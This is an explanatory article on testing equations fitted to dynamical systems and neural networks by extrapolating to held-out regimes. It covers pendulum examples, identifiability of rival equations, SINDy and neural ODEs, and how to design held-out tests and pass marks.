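# Testing mechanistic equations by extrapolation to held-out dynamical regimes

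## Fitted equations, trajectories and dynamical regimes

A mechanistic equation is meant to describe how a system's present state, inputs and parameters produce its next change. Physicists and engineers fit such equations to measurements of planets, fluids and machines, and machine learning researchers have begun to fit them to neural networks, whose internal activity also changes step by step. An equation can reproduce all the data it was fitted to and still be wrong about what produced them. One way to check is to test it by extrapolation, comparing its predictions with the system's behaviour under conditions that the data did not include.

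Johannes Kepler's laws are descriptive: they summarise the planets' observed paths as ellipses without explaining what produces them. Isaac Newton's equations explain the paths by giving the force on a body at every moment. In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) write that Newton's equations made a moon landing possible and that Kepler's model alone would not have.

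### A pendulum and its vocabulary

A pendulum with friction and a motor at its pivot is enough to introduce the terms that the tests need. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a course text from MIT, writes its motion as

$$ml^2\ddot\theta + b\dot\theta + mgl\sin\theta = u$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from hanging straight down, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the strength of gravity, $b$ the friction and $u$ the torque from the motor. One dot marks a rate of change and two dots an acceleration.

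The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the input, settles what happens next. For the pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone would not do, because a pendulum passing the bottom on its way left has the same angle as one on its way right. With $\omega$ for the angular velocity, the equation becomes a pair:

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = \frac{u - b\omega - mgl\sin\theta}{ml^2}$$

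The two right-hand sides make up the vector field, the function that gives the rate of change of the state at every point in state space (here, the plane of all angles and velocities). A trajectory is the path the state follows over time from one starting state. Mass, length, friction and gravity are parameters, which stay constant during a run, while the torque is an input, which acts from outside and may vary. A computer predicts a trajectory by taking a small step along the vector field and repeating this from each new state. A prediction made this way is called a rollout.

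With friction and no torque, the pendulum ends up hanging still. That state is an attractor, a set of states to which trajectories settle, and the starting states that lead there form its basin of attraction. The pendulum can also stay balanced upright, but the slightest push makes it fall. Tedrake works out the basins for a pendulum in a fluid so viscous that its velocity depends only on its angle. Every starting angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ leads to rest at zero, and the upright positions are the borders of this basin.

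Suppose the motor applies a constant torque $u$, treated as another parameter. The pendulum can rest where gravity balances the motor, at $\sin\theta = u/mgl$. For a torque between zero and $mgl$, there are two such angles per turn, one stable and one unstable. As the torque grows, they move closer together until they meet at 90 degrees and vanish, and beyond that point the pendulum turns forever. A qualitative change like this at a critical parameter value is called a bifurcation. Rosales (2018), in *Bifurcations for a Driven Damped pendulum*, adds that when friction is weak, sustained rotation becomes possible at some torque below $mgl$. Over a range of torques, the same pendulum can then either stay at rest or keep turning, depending on its starting state.

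A regime is a range of starting states, parameters, inputs or times within which a system behaves in one characteristic way. Resting and turning are two regimes of a pendulum. Suppose an engineer fits an equation to recordings of a pendulum resting under weak torques. Further recordings from the same range of torques are in-distribution. Turning is a held-out regime if the engineer used no data from it to fit the equation or to choose that equation over another.

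The same ideas apply to neural networks. Tedrake's smallest example is a single neuron that feeds its activity $x$ back to itself with weight $w$, so that $\dot x = -x + \tanh(wx)$. The activity has one resting value when $w \le 1$ and three when $w > 1$, two of which are stable. Because the neuron can stay at either stable value, it is a model of a very simple memory.

### What the equation describes

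Researchers fit equations to three different objects, and much confusion about what a test has shown comes from mixing them up.

One object of study is the hidden state of a trained network, the list of numbers it carries from step to step. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, which update their hidden state with each new input, to imitate random processes that jump between a few discrete conditions. Without input, the hidden state settled to a single fixed point from every random starting point they tested. With random noise as input, it moved along closed orbits, which widened as the variance of the noise grew. Data recorded only without input would therefore contain no orbits.

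A network can have a hidden state of this kind even if it does not process a sequence. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, explain this for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output: $h_{k+1} = h_k + f_k(h_k)$. This is the same arithmetic as one step of a simple numerical solver for a differential equation, with depth in place of time.

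An equation may also describe the behaviour of a network that predicts an outside system. The variables are then those of the outside system, such as a planet's position, but the data are the network's predictions. *A Data-Driven Method for Modeling Creep-Fatigue Stress-Strain Behavior Using Neural ODEs* (2025) describes a procedure of this type, in which one trains a network on a system whose equations are unknown, reads the states and their rates of change off the trained network, and fits a short equation to them.

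The remaining object is the outside system itself, where the data are measurements instead of a network's outputs. Brunton and colleagues mostly study this case, with examples ranging from simple oscillators to the vortices that a fluid sheds behind an obstacle.

An equation should be tested against the system it is meant to describe. An equation for a network's predictions is correct if it matches those predictions, including the mistaken ones. Comparing it with the real planets could make it look wrong when the error is in the network. Newton's law may be a poor description of a network that predicts planetary motion, even though it describes the planets very well.

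### Why interpretability researchers want equations

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The networks that Torre and colleagues analysed most closely have 150 hidden units, and so 22,500 weights between those units alone. Reading the weights one by one reveals little. A short equation for the same dynamics would explain what the network computes. It would also predict what the network does on untested inputs, which would help anyone who has to rely on it.

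There is some reason to think short equations exist for at least some networks. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) relies on a result for recurrent networks with low-rank weight matrices, which combine only a few independent patterns. With $K$ patterns, $K$ variables are enough to describe the computation of all $N$ neurons.

Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, go further and build a network to suit the analysis. They place one fixed point in the vector field for each class of image, and training makes these points stable. The network takes an image as its starting state and assigns it the class of the attractor it reaches, so the basins of attraction determine how images are classified. Researchers can study such a classifier through its vector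 field without tracing each neuron's contribution. It is no more accurate than an ordinary network of the same size, and it takes more computation to run.

*On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) traces how researchers who extract equations from data came, early on, to treat an equation with few terms as interpretable by definition. It contrasts this with a "mechanism" definition, which requires understanding the physical meaning of a term. An equation can have few terms and fit the data well even if those terms don't correspond to anything that produces the motion, since several equations may fit equally well.

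### How researchers obtain the equations

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, is the method of Brunton and colleagues. It starts from the assumption that only a few terms matter in the true equation. The user records the state at many moments in a matrix $X$, with the rates of change in a matrix $\dot X$, and then writes down a library $\Theta(X)$ of candidate terms such as constants, powers, products and sines. The method looks for a table of coefficients $\Xi$, most of them zero, that satisfies

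$$\dot X = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

SINDy selects terms by repeated regression. An ordinary least-squares fit gives every candidate term a coefficient. The algorithm then sets all coefficients smaller in magnitude than a threshold $\lambda$ to zero, refits the remaining terms and repeats until the set of terms stops changing. A higher threshold gives a shorter equation, and Brunton and colleagues suggest choosing it at the point where further terms add little accuracy. For the undriven pendulum, a library of $1, \theta, \omega, \theta^2, \theta\omega, \omega^2, \sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ would ideally yield two terms for the acceleration: $\omega$ with coefficient $-b/ml^2$ and $\sin\theta$ with coefficient $-g/l$. The method's weak point is the choice of library, which *Ensemble-SINDy*, a later extension, calls crucial. That paper acknowledges that the chosen library is not guaranteed to be able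 to describe the system, and recommends starting with low-order polynomials and adding terms until the models are both sparse and accurate.

Symbolic regression searches over whole expressions instead of using the fixed library. In the classic form, genetic programming, the computer assembles candidate formulas from simple building blocks, scores them against the data, alters them by evolutionary rules and repeats this over many generations. Since a long enough formula can fit noise, the user also has to penalise length, usually by keeping a formula only if no shorter one is as accurate. Brunton and colleagues describe the search as computationally demanding and hard to scale to large systems. They were arguing for an alternative, but the computational demand follows from the number of possible expressions. Newer versions guide the search with neural networks or have a transformer propose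 the formulas, according to the short survey in *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026). Some authors count SINDy itself as a form of symbolic regression.

Neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, give up on a readable formula. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, let a neural network supply the rate of change:

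$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = f(h(t), t, \theta)$$

Here $h$ is the state and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, not an angle. A numerical solver follows the resulting vector field from a starting state, and training adjusts the weights until the trajectories match the data. That paper uses "black box" to describe the solver, but the term also fits the learned field. In one of the paper's time-series experiments, the network for a four-dimensional state has a single hidden layer of 20 units and roughly 180 adjustable parameters, none of which has a meaning of its own the way $g/l$ does.

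The methods can also be combined. The creep-fatigue procedure trains a neural ODE, then applies SINDy to it, so the network supplies the rates of change that SINDy needs. *world2vec* (2026) learns the state variables from high-dimensional observations. Across 71 benchmark systems, it compares a SINDy equation for those variables with an ordinary neural network and a baseline in which the state never changes.

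### From the fitted range to the rest

An equation that matches in-distribution trajectories can fail badly outside them. Suppose that all recordings of a pendulum come from swings of less than 30 degrees, and that the library contains polynomials but no sine. A natural result is an equation with $\theta - \theta^3/6$ in place of $\sin\theta$. Within 30 degrees the two expressions differ by less than a tenth of a percent, which measurement noise would easily hide.

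The cubic equation is inaccurate at larger angles. Its cubic expression falls to zero at about 140 degrees, so it places the upright balance point there instead of at 180 degrees. A real pendulum released at rest from 150 degrees swings back down, but the equation predicts that it will go over the top with ever-growing acceleration. Under a constant torque, the equation predicts a bifurcation at a torque about 6 percent too low. Past the bifurcation, it predicts a runaway, whereas the real pendulum keeps rotating.

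In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) argues that models of the wrong mathematical form generally fail in this way. On this view, a model generalises only if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true equation exactly and the data are sufficient to identify that setting. SINDy can meet this condition when its library contains the right terms, but a deep network used in place of the equation cannot, however much data it is trained on. Rowan illustrates the claim with the steady state of an equation for how two mixed substances separate. SINDy, given a nine-term library that included the true terms, recovered an equation that held outside the training range. A neural network in the same role fitted the training data but diverged from the true solution outside that range.

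The argument is plausible as a warning, but "only" is too strong. Rowan admits that there is no definite proof, and the illustration is a single system without time dependence. In the same example, a network that maps inputs directly to outputs, without a differential equation, did better outside the training range than the network used in place of the equation. One would not expect this if generalisation depended only on the form of the model. Rowan's definition of generalising also requires agreement within a chosen tolerance over a chosen region, rather than a perfect match. By that standard, the cubic pendulum passes at 45 degrees, where its error is under half a percent, and fails at 150.

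## Why several equations can fit the same trajectories

The cubic pendulum equation is slightly wrong even below 30 degrees, so precise enough recordings would reveal the error. Other wrong equations have no error on the recorded trajectories, so neither better instruments nor more recordings of the same motion can rule them out.

### Three systems on one circle

Take a system with two variables, $x$ and $y$, and let $r$ be the distance of the state from the origin, so that $r^2 = x^2 + y^2$. Suppose the recordings show the state moving anticlockwise around the unit circle, where $r = 1$, at one radian per unit of time. All three of these systems fit:

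$$\text{(a)}\quad \dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = x$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad \dot x = -r^2 y, \qquad \dot y = r^2 x$$

$$\text{(c)}\quad \dot x = -y + x(1-r^2), \qquad \dot y = x + y(1-r^2)$$

On the unit circle, the factor $r^2$ in (b) equals one and the extra terms in (c) equal zero, so the three systems give the same rate of change at every recorded state. A rollout from any point on the circle follows the same path under all three, however long it runs.

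The differences are easier to see in polar coordinates $(r, \varphi)$. Because $r\dot r = x\dot x + y\dot y$, the radius is constant in (a) and (b), while in (c) it changes at the rate $\dot r = r(1-r^2)$. The angle grows at rate 1 in (a) and (c) and at rate $r^2$ in (b).

The three equations give different trajectories from $r = 2$. Under (a), the state circles at radius 2 with angular speed 1. Under (b), it follows the same circle at angular speed 4. Under (c), it turns at angular speed 1 but moves inward, reaching a radius of about 1.05 after one unit of time and then approaching $r = 1$. The equations also differ in how the state responds to a small push off the unit circle, which is an attractor only in (c).

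There are infinitely many more such rivals, because adding $1-r^2$ times any function to (a) produces another one. A preference for few terms, like SINDy's, favours (a) even when the recordings come from (c).

Measurement noise can hide the problem. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Discoverability* that noisy measurements no longer satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ exactly. A regression may then return a single best equation, but which one depends on the noise.

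### One wave, two equations

The same ambiguity arises for waves. The Korteweg-de Vries equation, a model of waves in shallow water, is

$$w_t + 6ww_x + w_{xxx} = 0$$

where $w$ is the height of the wave and the subscripts mark derivatives in time and space. One of its solutions is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

$$w(t,x) = \frac{c}{2}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{c}}{2}(x - ct - a)\right)$$

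Here $c$ is the hump's speed and $a$ is its position at time zero. Any fixed shape moving at speed $c$ solves the one-way wave equation $w_t + cw_x = 0$, so this hump also solves it, as Pan and Bölcskei (2026) note in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*.

A soliton of a different speed distinguishes the Korteweg-de Vries equation from the one-way equation. In the Korteweg-de Vries equation, a soliton's speed is twice its height, so a hump of height 0.5 moves at speed 1 and a hump of height 2 moves at speed 4. Someone who fitted the one-way equation to the first hump would predict speed 1 for the second as well. After ten units of time, the two equations' predictions for the second hump are 30 units of distance apart.

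In *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022), Scholl, Bacho and colleagues trace the example to a 2017 paper by Rudy and others. They knew of no other mention of the problem in earlier work on recovering equations in symbolic form.

### What makes an equation unique

Suppose two vector fields $F$ and $G$ both fit the data exactly. Their difference $H = F - G$ is then zero at every recorded state. Conversely, adding to $F$ any function that is zero at those states gives another exact fit. Scholl and colleagues conclude that $F$ is the only exact fit within a class of equations if and only if the zero function is the only function in the class that is zero at every recorded state. This criterion holds for any class closed under addition and subtraction.

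Identifiability therefore depends on the class of equations as well as on the data. Data on the unit circle are enough to single out (a) among linear equations, because the only linear function that vanishes on the whole circle is zero. They are not enough if polynomials are allowed, since $1 - x^2 - y^2$ also vanishes there. Enlarging the class can add equations that fit the data, but it cannot remove any.

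### Linear systems

A linear system has the form $\dot x = Ax$, where each entry of the matrix $A$ gives the effect of one variable on the rate of change of another. An invariant subspace of $A$ is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin that trajectories starting in it never leave. The standard theorem, which Stanhope and others published in 2014, assumes continuous, noise-free observation of every variable. A single trajectory then identifies $A$ if and only if it starts outside every proper invariant subspace of $A$.

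Pan and Bölcskei give an example of two different systems that can produce the same trajectories. In one, $\dot x_1 = x_1$ and $\dot x_2 = x_1 + x_2$. In the other, the second equation is $\dot x_2 = 5x_1 + x_2$. If $x_1$ starts at zero, it stays there and both systems reduce to $\dot x_2 = x_2$, so the data can't be used to determine the coefficient of $x_1$ in the second equation.

A randomly chosen starting state has probability zero of being one of these. Some matrices, however, cannot be recovered from a single trajectory, whatever its starting state. These matrices have more than one Jordan block for the same eigenvalue, which roughly means that two modes grow or decay at exactly the same rate. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each decay at rate 1 without interacting. If both start at 1, they stay equal, so $\dot x_1 = -x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1$ fit the trajectory just as well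 as the true equations.

If all entries of $A$ come from a continuous distribution, repeated eigenvalues also have probability zero. Researchers often summarize this by saying that almost all linear systems are identifiable from one trajectory. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory*, confirm this for exact data but add that it means little for large systems, because their score for how well a starting state identifies a random system tends to zero as the number of variables grows.

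The statement also excludes sparse systems, in which most entries of $A$ are exactly zero. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, study matrices of $n$ variables in which each entry is zero with probability $p$. With enough zeros, some variables have no influences acting on them and never change. If a third variable depends on two such constants, the data show only their combined effect, which many pairs of coefficients can produce. The probability that no trajectory identifies the system is at least

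$$1 - (1-p^n)^n - np^n(1-p^n)^{n-1}$$

which is the chance that at least two rows of the matrix contain only zeros. For ten variables, this comes to about 3 percent when $p = 0.7$ and about 91 percent when $p = 0.9$.

In large systems, the change is abrupt. Above a sparsity of $1 - \ln(n)/n$, almost every matrix is unidentifiable from any single trajectory, and below it almost none is. At the threshold, each variable has about $\ln n$ influences on average. Casolo and colleagues cite a 1,222-gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* that has roughly one influence per gene, whereas the threshold for a network of that size is about seven.

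This analysis counts every matrix as a possible rival, but a researcher who expects a sparse system would reject dense ones, which could in principle rule out the rivals in some cases. Casolo and colleagues tested this with SINDy and with a linear neural ODE that penalised large coefficients, keeping only the fits that reproduced the trajectory well. Both methods misidentified more of the zero and non-zero entries as the true systems became sparser, except for SINDy on small, very sparse systems, where setting most coefficients to zero is usually right anyway.

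More trajectories help narrow down which equations fit. Pan and Bölcskei prove that trajectories from starting states that together span the state space are enough to identify any linear system. If the starting states do not span it, at least two different linear systems will produce the same trajectories from all of them.

### Nonlinear systems

Pan and Bölcskei also ask how closely two equations must agree when their solutions nearly agree. For each equation, they collect all solutions that start in a given region of states and run for a fixed time. They then match each solution of either equation to the nearest solution of the other, and define the distance between the equations as the largest gap between matched solutions.

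For linear systems with bounded coefficients, the distance between solutions is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the difference between the matrices, so if the solutions match to within $\varepsilon$, the matrices differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear equations whose rates of change at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those states. Their vector fields can differ by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so making the match a hundred times closer tightens the bound on the equation only tenfold. Both results require solutions from the whole region, and the nonlinear one limits the error only inside it.

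*When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the equation may be any continuous function, one trajectory can identify it only if the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the region. Analytic functions, which include polynomials, sines and exponentials, have a convergent Taylor series around every point. If the equation is known to be analytic, one trajectory is enough when the system is chaotic on an attractor whose fractal dimension exceeds the number of variables minus one. In a chaotic system, trajectories from almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. The Lorenz attractor, a standard example with three variables, meets the condition because its dimension is about 2.06.

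By contrast, when a system has an analytic conserved quantity, no single trajectory can identify its equations among all analytic ones. If the quantity $g$ keeps the value $g_0$ throughout a trajectory, then $g - g_0$ is zero along it, and adding any term multiplied by $g - g_0$ to the equations leaves the fit unchanged. Systems (a) and (b) conserve $r^2$, and a frictionless pendulum conserves energy.

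Prior knowledge can narrow the candidates to one equation. Shumaylov and colleagues show that (a) is the only fit if one knows that the radius is constant and considers only vector fields whose matrix of partial derivatives is skew-symmetric. That condition excludes (b) and (c).

Their subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is stronger than their results. They show that a non-chaotic trajectory spiralling into the origin identifies its equation among analytic ones. The same argument covers (c) started at $r = 2$, because the spiral crosses every ray from the origin infinitely often. This is of little practical use, however, because after one turn the radius is within about two millionths of 1, and any real instrument would record a circle from then on.

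### Form, constants and hidden coordinates

Systems (a), (b) and (c) contain different terms. Sometimes the terms are known and only the constants are uncertain, which is the older problem of parameter estimation. Without its motor, the pendulum's motion depends on the constants only through the ratios $b/ml^2$ and $g/l$. Doubling the mass $m$ and the friction $b$ leaves both ratios unchanged, so recordings of free swings can determine the ratios but not the mass. New starting angles do not help, because pendulums with the same ratios have the same acceleration at every angle and velocity. A known torque from the motor would distinguish them, because it accelerates the heavier pendulum less.

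Ambiguity also arises when part of the state is unobserved, as when neuroscientists record only some of the neurons in a circuit. Suppose that (a) is the true system but only $x$ is measurable. Replacing the hidden $y$ with $z = 2y$ gives $\dot x = -z/2$ and $\dot z = 2x$. This changes every coefficient, but both systems can produce exactly the same trajectories of $x$. They describe the same motion in different coordinates, so no extrapolation test on $x$ can distinguish them.

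The theorems above on linear and nonlinear systems all assume that one observes the full state. According to Casolo and colleagues, identifying a system from partial observations is generally impossible without strong assumptions about how the measurements relate to the state.

### The same equation in different regimes

In practice, researchers search a limited set of equations with finite data, so the theorems do not settle how often they will find the right one. Comparing different systems is not a clean way to find out, because some equations are harder to recover than others whatever the data. Gallo and colleagues avoided this by keeping one equation and varying only its forcing. They used Lorenz-84, a model of large-scale atmospheric flow:

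$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x_0 &= A(F - x_0) - (x_1^2 + x_2^2)\\
\dot x_1 &= G + (x_0 - 1)\,x_1 - B\,x_0x_2\\
\dot x_2 &= (x_0 - 1)\,x_2 + B\,x_0x_1
\end{aligned}$$

With $A$, $B$ and $G$ constant, changing the forcing $F$ moves the system from rest at a fixed point to limit cycles (closed loops that attract nearby trajectories) and then to chaos. The experiment covered one fixed-point regime, a small and a large limit cycle, and five chaotic regimes. It tested whether SINDy and PySR (an evolutionary symbolic regression program) could recover the equations from settled trajectories in each regime.

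The score, Soft F1, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both the terms and their coefficients. An exact coefficient earns full credit, one half the true size earns about 0.37, and a missing or spurious term earns about 0.05. The final score combines the average credit over the recovered terms with the average over the true ones. With noise-free data and exact derivatives, the two methods reached these scores:

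| Regime | SINDy | PySR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 |
| Small limit cycle | about 0.64 | about 0.89 |
| Large limit cycle | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Five chaotic regimes | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |

The large cycle and the chaotic regimes reached 0.99 with about 2,100 samples, while the other two did not reach it even with 10,000. The equation had the same form throughout, so the regime must account for most of the difference.

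To explain the scores, Gallo and colleagues compute a moment matrix, which contains the average product of each pair of library terms over the recorded states. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how close some combination of terms is to zero on those states. If the eigenvalue is zero, some combination is zero at every recorded state, as $1 - x^2 - y^2$ is on the unit circle, and the data cannot be used to distinguish equations that differ only by a multiple of that combination. The eigenvalue was zero at the fixed point and about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ on the small cycle. On the large cycle it was about 25 times higher, close to the values for chaotic trajectories.

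The two poor scores therefore have different remedies. When the researchers gave both methods only the true terms, both recovered the equation perfectly on the small cycle, but at the fixed point SINDy scored 0 and PySR 0.49, because even the true terms can be combined into other equations that fit a single state. SINDy's settings were also partly responsible for its limited score on the small cycle. With settings adjusted using knowledge of the true coefficients, it recovered the equation from about 30 noise-free samples, but 2 percent measurement noise reduced the score to 0.60.

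In another test, the researchers removed every true term from the library. On two of the five small-cycle trajectories, SINDy still predicted held-out data with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Those data came from later in the same trajectory, and therefore the same regime, so they did not reveal the error. Such a wrong equation can also misstate the physics. For example, on a circular orbit, a spring of the right stiffness exerts exactly the same force as gravity, although the spring's pull grows with distance and gravity's weakens.

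The scores show that discovery does not always require chaos, at least when the true terms are in the library, but chaos may still matter. The same study used Lorenz-96, a five-variable system, as a check. SINDy scored only about 0.10 on its large limit cycle and about 1.0 on the chaotic regimes, with a similar number of effectively independent samples. Some combinations of library terms vanished on both of the system's limit cycles. All the experiments used simulated systems with fully observed states, so the size of these differences with real measurements is unknown.

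Gallo and colleagues also tried a system of the same type as (c). Neither method could determine the equation from 600 noise-free samples on the unit circle. Both recovered it exactly when half the samples were replaced with samples from the early parts of trajectories that started at different radii.

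## Designing the held-out test

Samples from other radii settled the equation in that experiment because rival equations disagree there. A researcher can use the same disagreement to test an equation after fitting it. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the rival equations that fit the training data.
2. Simulate them and find conditions where their predictions differ by much more than the measurement noise.
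3. Hold out those conditions by whole trajectory and whole regime, never by random time points.
4. Fix the score and the pass mark.
5. Freeze the equation and run the test once.

Researchers who can run new experiments collect the held-out data after step 2. Those with only existing recordings must set whole regimes aside before they fit anything. They can still do step 2, because they can simulate the rivals from the held-out starting states without looking at what the real system did next.

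### Finding where rivals disagree

Rival equations often appear during fitting, when a different threshold, library or random seed gives another equation with an equally small error. Others come from theory, or from adding a term that is zero on the data, such as $1-r^2$ when the data lie on the unit circle. The list of rivals doesn't have to be complete, because its purpose is to show where to test. A measurement there counts against any equation that predicts it wrongly, including equations that aren't on the list.

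Flexible networks can also help locate the disagreement. Rowan trained ten networks from different random starting weights on the same noise-free data. The networks agreed inside the training region and tended to diverge outside it, for all three region sizes tried.

*GPdoemd* (2018), which describes a software package for designing experiments, traces the principle of step 2 to Hunter and Reiner in 1965: run the next experiment where the models' predictions differ most. The circle systems (a) and (b) show how much the choice matters. Because (b) turns $r^2$ times as fast as (a), their predictions from the same starting point are, after time $t$, a distance

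$$d = 2r\left|\sin\frac{(r^2-1)\,t}{2}\right|$$

apart. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate and that the measurement comes at $t = 0.1$. At $r = 2$, the predictions differ by about 0.60, or 12 noise widths. At $r = 1.01$, they differ by about 0.002, or 0.04 noise widths. No training run started at $r = 1.01$ either, but a measurement there decides nothing. Someone who chose the equation closer to the measured position would be wrong about 49 percent of the time, and would need nearly 90,000 repeated measurements to learn as much as from one at $r = 2$.

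The measurement time also matters. At $r = 1.01$, the predictions take about 30 units of time to become 0.60 apart. At $r = 2$, they are farthest apart at about $t = 1.05$ and coincide again at about $t = 2.09$, when (b) has gained a full turn on (a).

A held-out condition can distinguish (a) from (b) even when the training data surround it. With training states on the unit circle, the two equations' predictions from a start at $r = 0.5$ are 0.37 apart after one unit of time, or about 7 noise widths. Rowan counts a prediction as extrapolation only if the input lies outside the smallest convex region containing some chosen, high share of the training inputs. Here that region would be the whole disc, so the start at $r = 0.5$ would count as interpolation.

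The difference also has to exceed the uncertainty in the predictions, which comes mainly from the fitted constants. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, took both kinds of uncertainty into account when choosing experiments to separate four models of a biochemical network, one of which had generated the data. Even with up to 100 additional experiments, between 59 and 90 percent of the runs were inconclusive, depending on the decision rule, because the noise was often larger than the differences between predictions. Two of the models were especially hard to tell apart, and leaving out the false one of that pair reduced the inconclusive share to between 3 and 22 percent. In a real experiment nobody knows which model to leave out, so the remedy is to reduce the noise or measure more variables.

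The same search can run over input signals instead of starting states. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models of opsins, proteins that let current into a cell when light strikes them. The models differ in how many conformations the protein can take. In a simulation where the three-state model was the true one, the usual test signal, a single rectangular pulse of light, did not distinguish it from the four-state model, which was flexible enough to fit the response equally well. A computer then searched for the light signal that maximized the squared difference between the two models' outputs, within limits on the signal's strength. After several rounds of refitting the models and redesigning the signal, the three-state model predicted the response better than the four-state model.

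An experiment that is good for telling equations apart may be poor for measuring their constants. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) treats these as separate design goals.

### Splitting the data

Random time points make a poor test set because their neighbours are in the training set. If a recording of motion on the unit circle has a measurement every 0.01 units of time, the state moves only a fifth of the width of the noise between measurements. Any smooth curve through the neighbouring points will predict a missing one, without an equation for the motion. All measurements from one run should therefore go on the same side of the split.

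Splitting by run is still not enough, because a second run from another point on the unit circle is a new trajectory that (a), (b) and (c) all predict correctly. The wrong Lorenz-84 equations passed their test for the same reason. For the circle systems, the researcher has to hold out for the test every run that starts well away from the unit circle.

Data used to choose an equation are also training data. Suppose a researcher tries ten SINDy thresholds and keeps the equation that predicts best at $r = 1.5$. The runs at $r = 1.5$ are then no longer held out, even though no regression used them, and the final test must use another radius. If there are several held-out regimes, each should have its own score, because an average over nine easy regimes and one hard one can hide a failure in the hard one.

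### Choosing a score and a pass mark

When the size of the noise is known, a natural score is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(\text{prediction}_i - \text{measurement}_i)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the sum covers every measured number. If the equation is right and the noise is Gaussian, $\chi^2$ is about equal to the number of measurements. With 100 numbers, it stays below 124 in 95 percent of tests, so 124 is a reasonable pass mark.

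A single position on the plane has two coordinates, so the mark is about 6. Suppose (a) is true and the starting state is known exactly. At $r = 2$ and $t = 0.1$, equation (b) scores about 145 on average and fails. At $r = 1.01$, it passes 95 percent of the time, as often as the true equation.

An alternative is to rank the rival models and keep the best. Olofsson and colleagues cite a 1990 objection by Buzzi-Ferraris and others that ranking only selects the least inaccurate model. In one comparison, Olofsson and colleagues tested ranking by probability against a $\chi^2$ test, using four models of a chemical reaction and randomly chosen experiments. Ranking discarded the true model in 40.6 percent of 500 runs, while the $\chi^2$ test discarded it in 4.4 percent. But the $\chi^2$ test needed about three times as many experiments and left 9.8 percent of the runs undecided.

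Ranking can also hide that none of the candidates is right. When Pagnier and colleagues simulated a six-state opsin and compared only the three-state and four-state models, the four-state model ranked first with an average error of 0.226. Its error was 0.228 when they compared the same two models on a simulated four-state opsin, so a low error did not show that the model had the right structure.

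Their procedure selects a model only if its error falls below a preset threshold and its constants have stopped changing. If neither model meets both conditions within a maximum number of rounds, the result is "inconclusive". If both do, the procedure selects the one with fewer parameters, which reflects a preference for simplicity rather than a finding about the system. In the laboratory, the researchers instead ran a large fixed number of rounds to collect as much data as possible before the cell died.

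A noise-based pass mark doesn't work for every system. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise and any inexact equation would fail. The researcher can instead base the tolerance on the accuracy the application needs, or set it to a small fraction of the difference between the rival equations' predictions. The test region also has to be bounded because, as Rowan points out, a tiny error in a constant can produce arbitrarily large errors far enough away. In chaotic systems, small errors grow so fast that the score has to cover a limited time or use the statistics of the motion. The researcher should write down all these choices before seeing any held-out result.

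### What may be refitted

Freezing the equation means fixing its terms, its constants and the settings of the numerical solver. If it fails and the researcher changes it, the held-out regime has become training data, and the new version needs a new test. Sometimes, though, the held-out system differs from the original in a known way, and some refitting is reasonable. How much the test still covers depends on what the researcher refits:

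| Refitted for the held-out regime | What the test still covers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole equation, including its constants |
| Only a separately measured parameter | The form and the dependence on that parameter |
| All constants | Only the form |

For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, for example, the coefficient of $\sin\theta$ is 9.8. Predicting a swing from 150 degrees with that coefficient tests the whole equation. Suppose the researcher then switches to a second pendulum and measures its length with a ruler as half a metre. The correct coefficient, $9.8/l$, becomes 19.6. A mistaken equation with $9.8/l^2$ would match the first pendulum perfectly but give 39.2 for the second. If the researcher instead fits the coefficient to the second pendulum's swings, both equations will have 19.6, and the test can only show whether the acceleration varies as $\sin\theta$.

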